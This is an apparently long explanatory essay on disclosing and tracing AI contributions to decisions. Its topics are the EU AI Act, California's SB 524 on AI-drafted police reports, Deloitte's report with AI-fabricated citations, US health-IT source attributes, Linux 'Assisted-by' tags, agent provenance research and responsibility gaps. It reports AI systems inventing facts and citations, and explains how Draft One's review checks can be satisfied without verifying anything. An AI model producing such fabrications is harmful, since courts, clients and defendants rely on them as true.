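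Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also generally tell people when a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them, which serves as a machine-origin label for the person affected. Because this duty covers systems that only assist, a bank couldn't avoid it by saying that an employee had the final word.

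Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be fully automated, so the right covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

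The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council agreed on a fixed timetable in May. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert, the timetable includes the duty to tell people about a system's use.

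Even then, Article 86 may not help someone in OQ's position. It gives a right to an explanation of a decision "taken by the deployer". If SCHUFA ran an AI system and sent a bank only the resulting number, SCHUFA would arguably be the deployer, but the bank would take the decision. Read literally, the article would then give the applicant no right against either. A court could avoid this result by treating the bank as a user of the system, or by treating the score as SCHUFA's own decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR. Otherwise, the applicant will still have to rely on the GDPR and show that the bank drew strongly on the score.

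## California's law on AI-drafted police reports

Since January 1, 2026, California has required police who draft a report with certain AI programs to say so on the report and keep the program's first draft, so that others can compare it with the version the officer signed. European law, by contrast, lets people ask how an automated score affected them, but the answer comes from the company that calculated it.

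Many people act on a police report without having seen the events it describes. A supervisor approves it, a prosecutor uses it to choose charges, the defence looks for mistakes in it, and a judge may rely on it to decide whether to keep someone in jail. A bill analysis, California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), reports the state's public defenders as saying that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on these reports when filing cases. Public defenders oppose prosecutors in court and may be overstating this, but a mistake in a report can clearly affect many later decisions.

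### From body camera to report

The most popular program for drafting reports is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras. Axon claims that 600 departments use it and it has helped write 600,000 reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a report with the software. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer chooses one or more recordings, enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, and can speak or type extra details. A language model then writes a narrative with bracketed gaps for missing information. By default it writes in the first person, so the draft reads like the officer's own testimony. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that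 they have reviewed it, and submits it or pastes it into the department's own records system.

Draft One works only from the audio, so it misses anything that nobody said aloud. It can also misinterpret what it picks up. Sims, in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*, describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The officer caught that error, but a more plausible one would be easier to miss.

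Departments can turn on a safeguard that inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another safeguard requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which can be set from 10% to 40%. An officer can meet both requirements without checking the facts. Anyone skimming the draft would notice an absurd sentence, and a 10% minimum means changing only 40 words of a 400-word draft, so deleting two harmless sentences could be enough. Police in Warren, Michigan, used the 10% setting in a trial, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

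### No record of who wrote what

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its original draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the only evidence of which sentences the program had written was the officer's memory, which Zindulka's experiment suggests is unreliable.

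An Axon product manager had told a police audience that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every draft they type. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed draft, combines the work of two authors. EFF's argument is better, because a word processor can't introduce a false claim about a suspect. Axon also has a more ordinary reason for not storing text in the browser version: keeping copies of reports out of systems that the department doesn't use for its records.

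Some departments couldn't tell which reports officers had written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure line at the bottom of each report, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. A label disclosing AI use can therefore help auditors find documents as well as warn readers.

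### What Senate Bill 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025. Summaries of the law differ, so the details here come from the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces.

Every police agency must have a policy requiring AI-drafted reports to name each AI program used, either on every page or in the body. The report must also state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". This wording is the same whether AI wrote one sentence or the whole report.

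The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct". This is a stronger promise than Axon's default statement, in which the officer states a belief that the report accurately represents their recollection.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines this draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so the agency doesn't have to keep later, edited versions. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's summary, says agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits. The mistake probably comes from earlier versions of the bill. In the legislature's September 2025 analysis, a police officers' association was still objecting to a requirement to keep "all drafts", although by then the bill covered only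 the first draft.

The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report. The trail doesn't have to record what the officer changed. The law doesn't expressly require the agency to keep the footage itself, so how long a recording is kept depends on other rules.

Finally, an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. This protects an officer who corrects the AI's mistake, because a lawyer can't treat the mistake as the officer's first account of events.

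The law covers programs that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It probably doesn't cover an officer who uses a general chatbot to polish a typed report. KIRO 7's *Seattle's OPA urges SPD to create policy* describes a Seattle officer who used AI tools for grammar and tone, then typed in their suggestions. A log in a product like Draft One wouldn't record this use. The law also sets no penalty for violations and gives courts no instructions for handling reports that break its rules.

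### Axon's new setting

After the law passed, EFF warned that Draft One as then designed would create major problems for departments trying to comply. Axon announced a feature for December 2025 that lets departments keep original drafts. It is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. A California department that leaves the feature off and doesn't keep the drafts some other way will therefore break the law.

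A second setting deletes drafts when the department deletes the recordings they were based on. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings. The company has also added a report that lists Draft One use across a department, which would have solved Lafayette's problem.

### One disputed sentence

A retained draft could provide a record of errors like one found in a test of Draft One in Australia. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a draft that said a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. On the body-camera footage, she said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the error while testing the program on a past case.

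Suppose instead that the sentence had ended up in a signed report in California. A defence lawyer could use the footage to show that the sentence misstated what the woman said. But the lawyer would learn from the label only that an AI program had written some or all of the report. The officer could blame the program, and the lawyer would struggle to prove otherwise.

If the lawyer obtains the first draft and finds the same sentence there, the officer probably failed to catch a machine's error. The lawyer can then ask whether the officer checked the footage, and look for other claims that the officer left unchanged from the draft. If the draft correctly said that there had been no threats, the officer replaced a true statement with a false one, which is much more serious. If the draft didn't mention threats, the officer added the sentence. The officer might have an innocent explanation, such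 as a conversation before the recording began, but would have to give it.

Draft One works an officer's spoken or typed details into its draft and doesn't store them separately. If the officer had typed "he has threatened her before", the claim would appear in the retained draft as if the program had taken it from the recording. Axon's log would show that the officer had added details, but not what they were. Storing the details separately would close this gap, but the law doesn't expressly require it.

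The lawyer also needs to obtain the draft. The law requires the agency to keep it but doesn't specify who may see it, so access depends on the ordinary rules for sharing evidence.

### Utah and other states

Utah passed its law earlier in 2025. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, police there must disclose when they have used generative AI to write all or part of a report or another law enforcement record, and the author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. Utah's law covers more documents than California's and applies whether or not the AI worked from a recording. But it doesn't require police to keep the first draft, so a lawyer there might have only the disclosure and the footage.

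EFF expected many more states to follow in 2026, but they seem to have been slow. In July, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* still named only California and Utah. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) also examines laws in Texas and Colorado, but those regulate AI more generally.

Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for legislation. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has refused AI-assisted narratives since September 2024, and Connecticut's prosecutors have imposed a moratorium. A refusal is simpler than California's law, but it still depends on officers admitting that they used AI.

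### Labels without drafts in Arizona

Two Arizona cases from November 2026 show what can happen when a police report discloses that AI helped write it but not how much the AI wrote. In one, a state trooper reported stopping Anthony Quidera for driving at more than 100 mph, smelling alcohol and finding open containers in his car. The report disclosed that a program called Truleo had helped write it from the trooper's account. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, couldn't tell how much of the report the program had written, and he released Quidera because he was "unable to determine probable cause", according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Prosecutors could still pursue the charges.

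ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes the second case, involving a Draft One report from Gilbert police. Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight, again because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. Separately, he rejected a felony charge because the narrative didn't show a threat of imminent injury. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised these concerns.

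California's police officers' association had predicted that labels would make reports seem less credible, and in Fenzel's court they did. But he objected to how little information the labels gave, and a retained draft would provide some of what he wanted. California's law might still not have helped him in time, because police don't have to attach the draft to the report. In Quidera's case, he also noted that the trooper's original account was missing. A first draft would show what Truleo wrote from that account, but not the account itself.

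County prosecutors responded by drafting a longer disclosure in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid". An officer couldn't truthfully sign that statement for a typical Draft One report, because the program writes the narrative from the recording.

### Compliance and careful reading

There is little evidence from California. In December 2025 San Diego's police department told officers that it authorised no AI tools for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. There seems to be no public count of how many of the state's roughly 600 police agencies have adopted a policy or switched on draft retention. Outsiders will find this hard to check because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting records. Defence lawyers can discover violations more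 easily, but only in their own cases.

Even full compliance wouldn't show how carefully an officer had read a draft, because an officer who checked every sentence and found nothing wrong would leave the same record as one who checked nothing. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warns that officers may stop checking closely after dozens of accurate drafts. Careful checking also takes time. Police1 says that in a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, AI assistance didn't significantly reduce writing time. A department that does save a lot of time should find out whether its officers are still checking the recordings.

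Retained drafts from many reports could show how often officers catch the AI's errors, which a single draft can't. Suppose an auditor compares 200 drafts with the footage and finds a factual error in 40 of them, and ten of those errors remain in the signed reports. The officers caught 30 of the 40, or 75%. Without the drafts, the auditor would find the ten remaining errors but wouldn't know how many the officers had caught. The law doesn't require such an audit, and a department may be reluctant to run one if defence lawyers could ask for the results.

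## Records and labels that follow machine advice through an organisation

In August 2025 a journalist asked the Australian government about a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, because some of the works cited in its footnotes didn't exist. Deloitte then traced the errors to AI tools. Its client learned of the problem only because an academic had looked up the references. California, by contrast, now requires police who draft a report with AI to disclose that on the report itself.

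### How Deloitte's footnotes went wrong

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the requirements for their benefits. Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department knew about one use, because it had agreed to Deloitte's proposal to help analyse the framework's computer code with ChatGPT-based tools hosted on the department's own systems.

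Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI their draft citations and a list of sources, and asked it to follow a style guide. This probably looked like clerical work, which may be why nobody thought to mention it.

Three days before the July 4 delivery date, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations emailed Deloitte a list of formatting problems, according to correspondence the department released. Three footnotes had links that led to a "page not found" error. It was reasonable to ask for a repair, since a dead link often means only that a page has moved, but nobody seems to have asked whether the sources existed.

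On August 22, the journalist first enquired about two books and an article that didn't exist, and a real article cited with the wrong title. Five days later, the journalist enquired about a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge. The judge's orders didn't contain the quotation or the paragraphs that the report cited.

On September 2 Deloitte told the finance department that AI had caused the citation errors, and that it had already explained this to its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In a letter released by the employment department, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations" but had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked it to return the final instalment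 of A$97,587.11.

Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune on October 7 that Deloitte would give a partial refund. The next day, finance officials told a Senate hearing that the firm had repaid A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22%, according to the Greens (2025), whose senators had questioned the officials. A week later, Deloitte's Australian chief executive admitted in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025) that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". Deloitte had earlier told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some of the errors.

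The corrected version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) disclosed a use of AI, but apparently not the one that led to errors in the footnotes. In a letter listing the changes, Deloitte said that the methodology sections now recorded the agreed AI tools for the technical work. The letter listed no disclosure about the citations. Readers of that disclosure would look for AI errors in the code analysis, where the correspondence mentions none, rather than in the footnotes. The report needed further corrections in February 2026.

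Deloitte also said that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the review concerned software, but it would mean that the findings did not depend much on the several sources the firm replaced.

A saved copy of the AI's input and output would have made the errors much easier to find. Someone with no knowledge of welfare law could have compared the two lists and looked up every work that appeared only in the output. This check would have missed any invented works already in the list that the team gave the AI, but the record would at least have shown that the problem began earlier.

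### What doctors could learn about a prediction

A US rule has given medical software a more systematic way of keeping information attached to a prediction, but the rule ends on December 28, 2026. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for medical-records software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

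The HTI-1 rule covers software that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Developers who include such a tool in certified software must give its users "source attributes", facts about how the tool works and what it is for. HIMSS, a health-technology association, lists several in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), including the tool's intended use, out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it uses particular demographic data.

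An entry on out-of-scope uses could be very useful. For a forecast of nursing-home stays, it might warn that the figure is not evidence that a particular patient has recovered. A description of the training data would also matter to a doctor whose patients differ from those in the data.

The doctor may never see this information, because a developer can comply by putting it behind a menu or a link instead of displaying it directly. The information also stays in the software, so if a doctor writes "high risk of readmission" in a letter to another clinic, the clinic receives that sentence without the link. Source attributes describe the tool in general, so they don't show whether a particular patient's data was incomplete.

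The rule that ends these duties, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out on October 28, 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that it removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, so the requirements will have lasted just under two years.

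When the agency proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The first reason is a serious one, since a doctor is unlikely to open a description of training data during a consultation. But the description may be more useful to a hospital committee that chooses software, which can study it once and then decide which warnings every doctor should see. The committee loses the information too, unless the hospital gets it by contract. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check which duties they still have under customer contracts, medical-device rules and anti-discrimination law.

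### A public register and a line in the code

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool, mainly for outsiders. Since 2024, central government departments have had to use it for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. A record names the tool's owner and explains the tool's purpose, data and risks, and how staff use its output to make decisions. The government publishes the records online.

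A journalist or council member who knows that a tool exists can learn a good deal from such a record. But the register describes tools, not individual outputs. If the bridge department had registered its program, the budget director would still have seen only "12 years" in the file and would have had no reason to search a government website. Adding a reference to the register beside the number would help and would take almost no effort.

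Programmers who work on the Linux operating system use a label that reaches the person deciding. Volunteers and companies propose changes to the system's core, the kernel, and senior programmers called maintainers accept or reject them. Each change carries a short message that ends with standard lines. In one of these, "Signed-off-by", contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. A maintainer who passes the change on adds their own "Signed-off-by" line, so the message also lists the people who relayed it.

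Under the Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants, a change made with an AI tool should carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version. The tool may not add its own sign-off, and the person submitting the change takes full responsibility for it. The maintainer sees the tag while reviewing the code, and it stays in the project's history. Someone who finds a fault in one model's code years later could search for other changes with the same tag.

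The tag relies on contributors to be honest, and it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote. It still gets information to the next person better than the other two schemes do, largely because Linux programmers already had a message that travelled with every change, and the tag could go there. A tag wouldn't fit in a bridge file that has room for only one number.

### Provenance for AI agents

Sources become harder to track when AI agents pass work to each other, because one request can set off many steps that no person sees. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that ordinary logs are too coarse for this. In their example, an agent has several add-on skills that each passed a safety review, but it breaks a regulation when it uses them together, which no review of a single skill would have revealed.

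One proposal sets three requirements for provenance records. Quantifiability means the records let people measure how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to a result. Traceability means the records establish what happened and what each party knew or should have known. Interventionability means the system produces the records continuously, so someone can stop a run before it does irreversible harm.

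For the first requirement, they define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* as

*κ* = Pr(*ω* | *τ*) − Pr(*ω* | *τ* without *p*),

where *τ* is the sequence of steps that the system took. In words, it is the chance of harm in the actual run minus the chance if someone had removed or neutralised that party's decisions. A party then bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution, provided that a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm. The standard is objective so that a company can't escape it by keeping poor documentation.

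Like the simple test of causation, this formula fails when two agents supply the same bad estimate and either one alone would have caused the harm. Each agent then gets a contribution of zero, so Hu and colleagues' rules would place all the responsibility on the institutions around the system, even if both agents were careless. To avoid this, an investigator would have to remove agents in combination, as in the earlier audit of a film recommender.

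### What the first experiments found

Hu and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step records can give early warning of failure. Their program converted each step of an agent's work into a standard entry listing what the agent observed, its action, the tool and settings, the result, the status and some background data. It then learned to recognise patterns that tended to come shortly before a failure. They tested several versions on four collections of tasks, including web browsing and customer service.

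All the trained versions ranked risky moments much better than chance, and better than a general-purpose language model without special training. One version sorted each moment into a small number of states that a person can inspect. In the web tasks, a badly aimed search had a risk score of 0.51, compared with 0.04 for a search that fitted the task. The bad searches came on average a quarter of the way through a run, which would leave time to step in.

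These results support a narrower claim than the paper's. The program predicted when an agent would fail at its task, not when it would harm someone. It didn't estimate *κ*, because nobody removed a component to see what would change. Nobody tested whether stopping the risky runs improved outcomes.

A warning is also weaker evidence of who is responsible than it seems. Hu and colleagues blame the search skill's developer for the bad searches, because the developer failed to set boundaries, and the platform's operator for a detour to an outside search engine. Both are plausible, but a bad search could also come from a vague request or a weak model. The records help investigators ask who was at fault, but people still have to argue about the answer.

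### One record for three steps

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends a chain of records with one entry for each handoff between agents. It also distinguishes predictions, recommendations, decisions and actions, which people easily confuse. If software agents did the analyst's and the manager's work, a record for the bridge department might look like this:

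| Field | Step 1: estimating program | Step 2: filing agent | Step 3: budget agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party in charge | Software supplier | Engineering department | Budget office |
| Received | 14 photographs | 12 years; range 4 to 15; underside not shown | 12 years |
| Passed on | 12 years; range 4 to 15; underside not shown | 12 years | Postpone the repair |
| Kind of output | Prediction | Copy of a prediction | Recommendation |
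| Caveats lost | None | Range and warning | None left to lose |
| Human check | None | None | None |

Each entry would also need a time, the software version and a reference to the previous entry. The software should write the entries as the work happens, because people are bad at remembering sources afterwards.

Most usefully, each step records both what it received and what it passed on. A simple program can compare the two and, if a warning has disappeared, hold the file before the director signs anything. The "received" row also helps assign blame. It shows that the budget agent never received the warning, so its operator is less at fault than the filing agent's operator, although the budget office could still have refused any estimate that came without a range.

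An office can also rerun an agent, which it can't do with a manager. It could give the budget agent the same file 100 times with the warning and 100 times without it. If the agent postponed the repair in 30 runs with the warning and 90 without, losing the warning raised the chance of postponement by 60 percentage points. That would be a fair estimate of the filing agent's effect on the recommendation, but not of its effect on the chance that concrete falls. The office can only run this test if the same version of the model is still available.

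### Whether a label changes what people do

A record or label is useful only if someone acts on it. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which nearly 5,000 American and British participants judged news headlines. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, participants thought it less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and even if a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

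In an experiment that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues published in 2025, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some saw the text labelled as the work of an AI, some saw it labelled as the work of a human expert, and others saw no label. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the arguments changed participants' views.

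The two results are compatible. People may rate a headline lower because of its origin but still find an argument convincing on its merits. For an office, the second result is more worrying, because a manager who knows that a program wrote a memo may be just as persuaded by it. The first result isn't reassuring either, since a label that lowers belief in true and false statements alike doesn't help readers tell them apart.

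Neither experiment measured how carefully people checked what they read. In studies of automation bias, radiologists grading mammograms and people consulting a chatbot about puzzles knew that the advice supposedly came from an AI, which was in effect a perfect machine-origin label, but they still often followed wrong advice. A label that gives readers something to check, such as "underside not shown", would probably help more than one that names only the machine, but these experiments didn't test it.

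### When every document carries a label

A label for any use of AI could end up on nearly every document, as could the disclosures that some judges require, and readers would stop noticing it. Automatic alerts cause a similar problem in medicine, where Ahmed and colleagues report that excessive or redundant warnings make staff less responsive to critical ones. The Linux guidance partly avoids this by telling contributors not to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

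Another solution is to label each report with the checks done on it. If AI has a part in every report, "AI-assisted" doesn't distinguish one report from another, but "citations looked up by a named person on July 3" still does. Deloitte's client would have learned more from seeing that such a line was missing than from seeing an AI label. The drawback is that people can sign this kind of statement without doing the checks, as with any signed statement.

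Many documents are also written partly by people and partly by AI, which a yes-or-no label can't describe. Deloitte's staff wrote the draft citations and an AI completed them, so the label "AI was used" would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped anyone find the fault. Such a label can also lead readers to overestimate the AI's role. Altay and Gilardi found that participants assumed AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. Labelling each task separately solves much of this, as long as the list stays short enough to read.

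Detailed records cost money, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this favours large companies and slows down useful systems. They reply that a lack of trust holds back the adoption of agents more than a lack of records does, so good records should speed up adoption. That may be right for agents that handle money or medical care, but it doesn't address the disadvantage to small companies, which would pay roughly the same to build the logging and have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

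Complete logs may also go unread. Reading a sample helps find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of an office's 5,000 records have lost a caveat, someone who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only one record in 1,000 has lost a caveat, the chance falls to about 5%. A program could check all 5,000 by comparing what each step received with what it passed on, but it would catch only the kinds of loss it was written to detect.

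## Whether relayed decisions leave a gap in responsibility

Investigators may know what each party did with a piece of advice and still disagree about whom to blame. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, nobody may be to blame. Others think someone is responsible but hard to single out, or that the public tends to blame the wrong person.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias argues that it is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. He claims that when a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation. He concludes that it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for some of what such machines do.

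With older machines, he says, the instructions determine who is responsible, even if nobody wrote them down. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns normally and the house catches fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no owner could have expected that.

A learning machine has no fixed list of things it might do. Matthias gives the example of an office tower's lift system that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker can reply that the system had changed its own settings since delivery, and that errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. Even with a mathematical proof that average waiting times will approach the minimum, nobody can predict which passengers will face a long wait.

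The argument fits few of the cases in policing, war and insurance well. nH Predict compared patients with earlier ones in a database, and the wrong classification of the school in Minab was an old human judgement. Facial recognition fits the argument better, because nobody can read a trained neural network like a list of rules. But police have known for years that these programs produce false matches.

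### Objections to each step

*Find the Gap* challenges the first step. People constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control, and if that cancelled responsibility, responsibility between humans would make no sense either. The paper draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify blame partly on the grounds that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. A manager who has to explain why she never questioned an estimate will probably question the next one. This is a good reason to demand explanations, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias's concern about fairness, since punishing an innocent manager would be unfair even if it made her colleagues more careful.

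The second step is weaker, because the people who deploy a machine choose to run the risk. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system is to blame for that decision when the system unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads, but think blaming developers is more controversial because developers have less power over such decisions.

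Foreseeing a type of harm is often enough for blame. If the bridge program gets 100 of every 1,000 estimates wrong, the director can be sure it will misjudge some bridges, even without knowing which. Matthias replies that a statistic about a machine's performance doesn't rule out errors, so we can't use it to decide who is responsible for one. Yet he concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling its lifts without adequately advertising their dangers. This applies to many real cases, because organisations often know about a system's limits and fail to pass them on.

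A few cases remain in which everyone took proper care. Matthias describes a program that checks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer badly, and requiring an expert to check the result would not help, since the program was made for places without one.

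Perhaps nobody is to blame for that patient's distress. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this and compare such harms to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. They require the risk to be as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then decide what counts as low enough, and the public might reasonably disagree. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what is reasonable.

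Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that no such gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes his reasoning: if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible; if we can't, and machines aren't suitable targets for blame, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

Matthias could accept nearly all of this. He also thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone when no one had enough control, and he calls that situation a "gap". The important disagreement is over how bad the situation is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry about it: people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm, victims are less likely to get compensation, and angry people with no proper target for their anger may find a scapegoat.

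Tigard also suggests that some machines could bear some kinds of responsibility. But, as *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* acknowledges, blaming someone makes little sense unless they can understand the complaint and respond to it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds. This might work for an agent that has outlived its owner, but Robert Dillon and Frances Walter had no trouble finding an organisation to sue or appeal against. In cases like theirs, making the program a defendant would mostly help the organisations that chose to use it.

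### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias identified only one of at least four responsibility gaps. The others can arise even when a machine doesn't learn.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the bridge department |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | Each employee has a good excuse for missing the danger |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | The manager can't tell the car's owner why the estimate was 12 years |
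| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | The supplier keeps its method secret, so the director can't explain it to the council |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | Nobody thinks it is their job to ask what the photographs leave out |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the city automatically compensated anyone hit by falling concrete, the car's owner would be paid but wouldn't get an explanation, and other bridges would be no safer. If the supplier published its method, the director could answer the council's questions, but this wouldn't help anyone foresee an accident if experts could work out the explanation only afterwards.

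Their own proposal is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The people and machines together must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as drivers' safety as well as the budget. At least one person in the chain must also understand what the system can and can't do, be aware of their responsibility for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that responsibility.

Relays make this second condition hard to meet. In the bridge department, the analyst who saw the warning about the underside of the deck had no say over the budget, and the director who controlled the budget never saw the warning. The department could fix this by sending the warning up to the director or by letting the analyst block a postponement.

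### Too many people, or the wrong one

In the problem of many hands, many people are responsible. In his 1980 article, Thompson had already rejected two of the options Bovens lists. Blaming the person at the top may single out someone who had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole group lets its members avoid questions about what each of them did. Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. In his view, an official is still responsible for an act even if someone else would have done the same thing.

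A person's responsibility does not shrink because others are also at fault, though people sometimes talk as if a fixed amount were shared out among everyone involved. If three managers each ignore an inspector's letter, each is as careless as one manager who ignores it alone. Responsibility is small only where a person's own contribution is small, and the law handles many small faults badly.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes blame that falls on the wrong person, or too heavily on one person. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But a relief valve had jammed open, and a maintenance worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which no indicator in the control room showed. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Even so, the presidential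 commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the reading as invalid. It came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose.

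Elish writes that American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the sensors and begun replacing them. Certification rules encourage blaming pilots. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its operators escaped most of the blame because they had no way to see that anything was wrong, and because investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents were publicised, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. If she is right, organisations should avoid naming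 a culprit in the first few days, when the operator's actions are often the only ones anyone knows about.

### Two cases and three remedies

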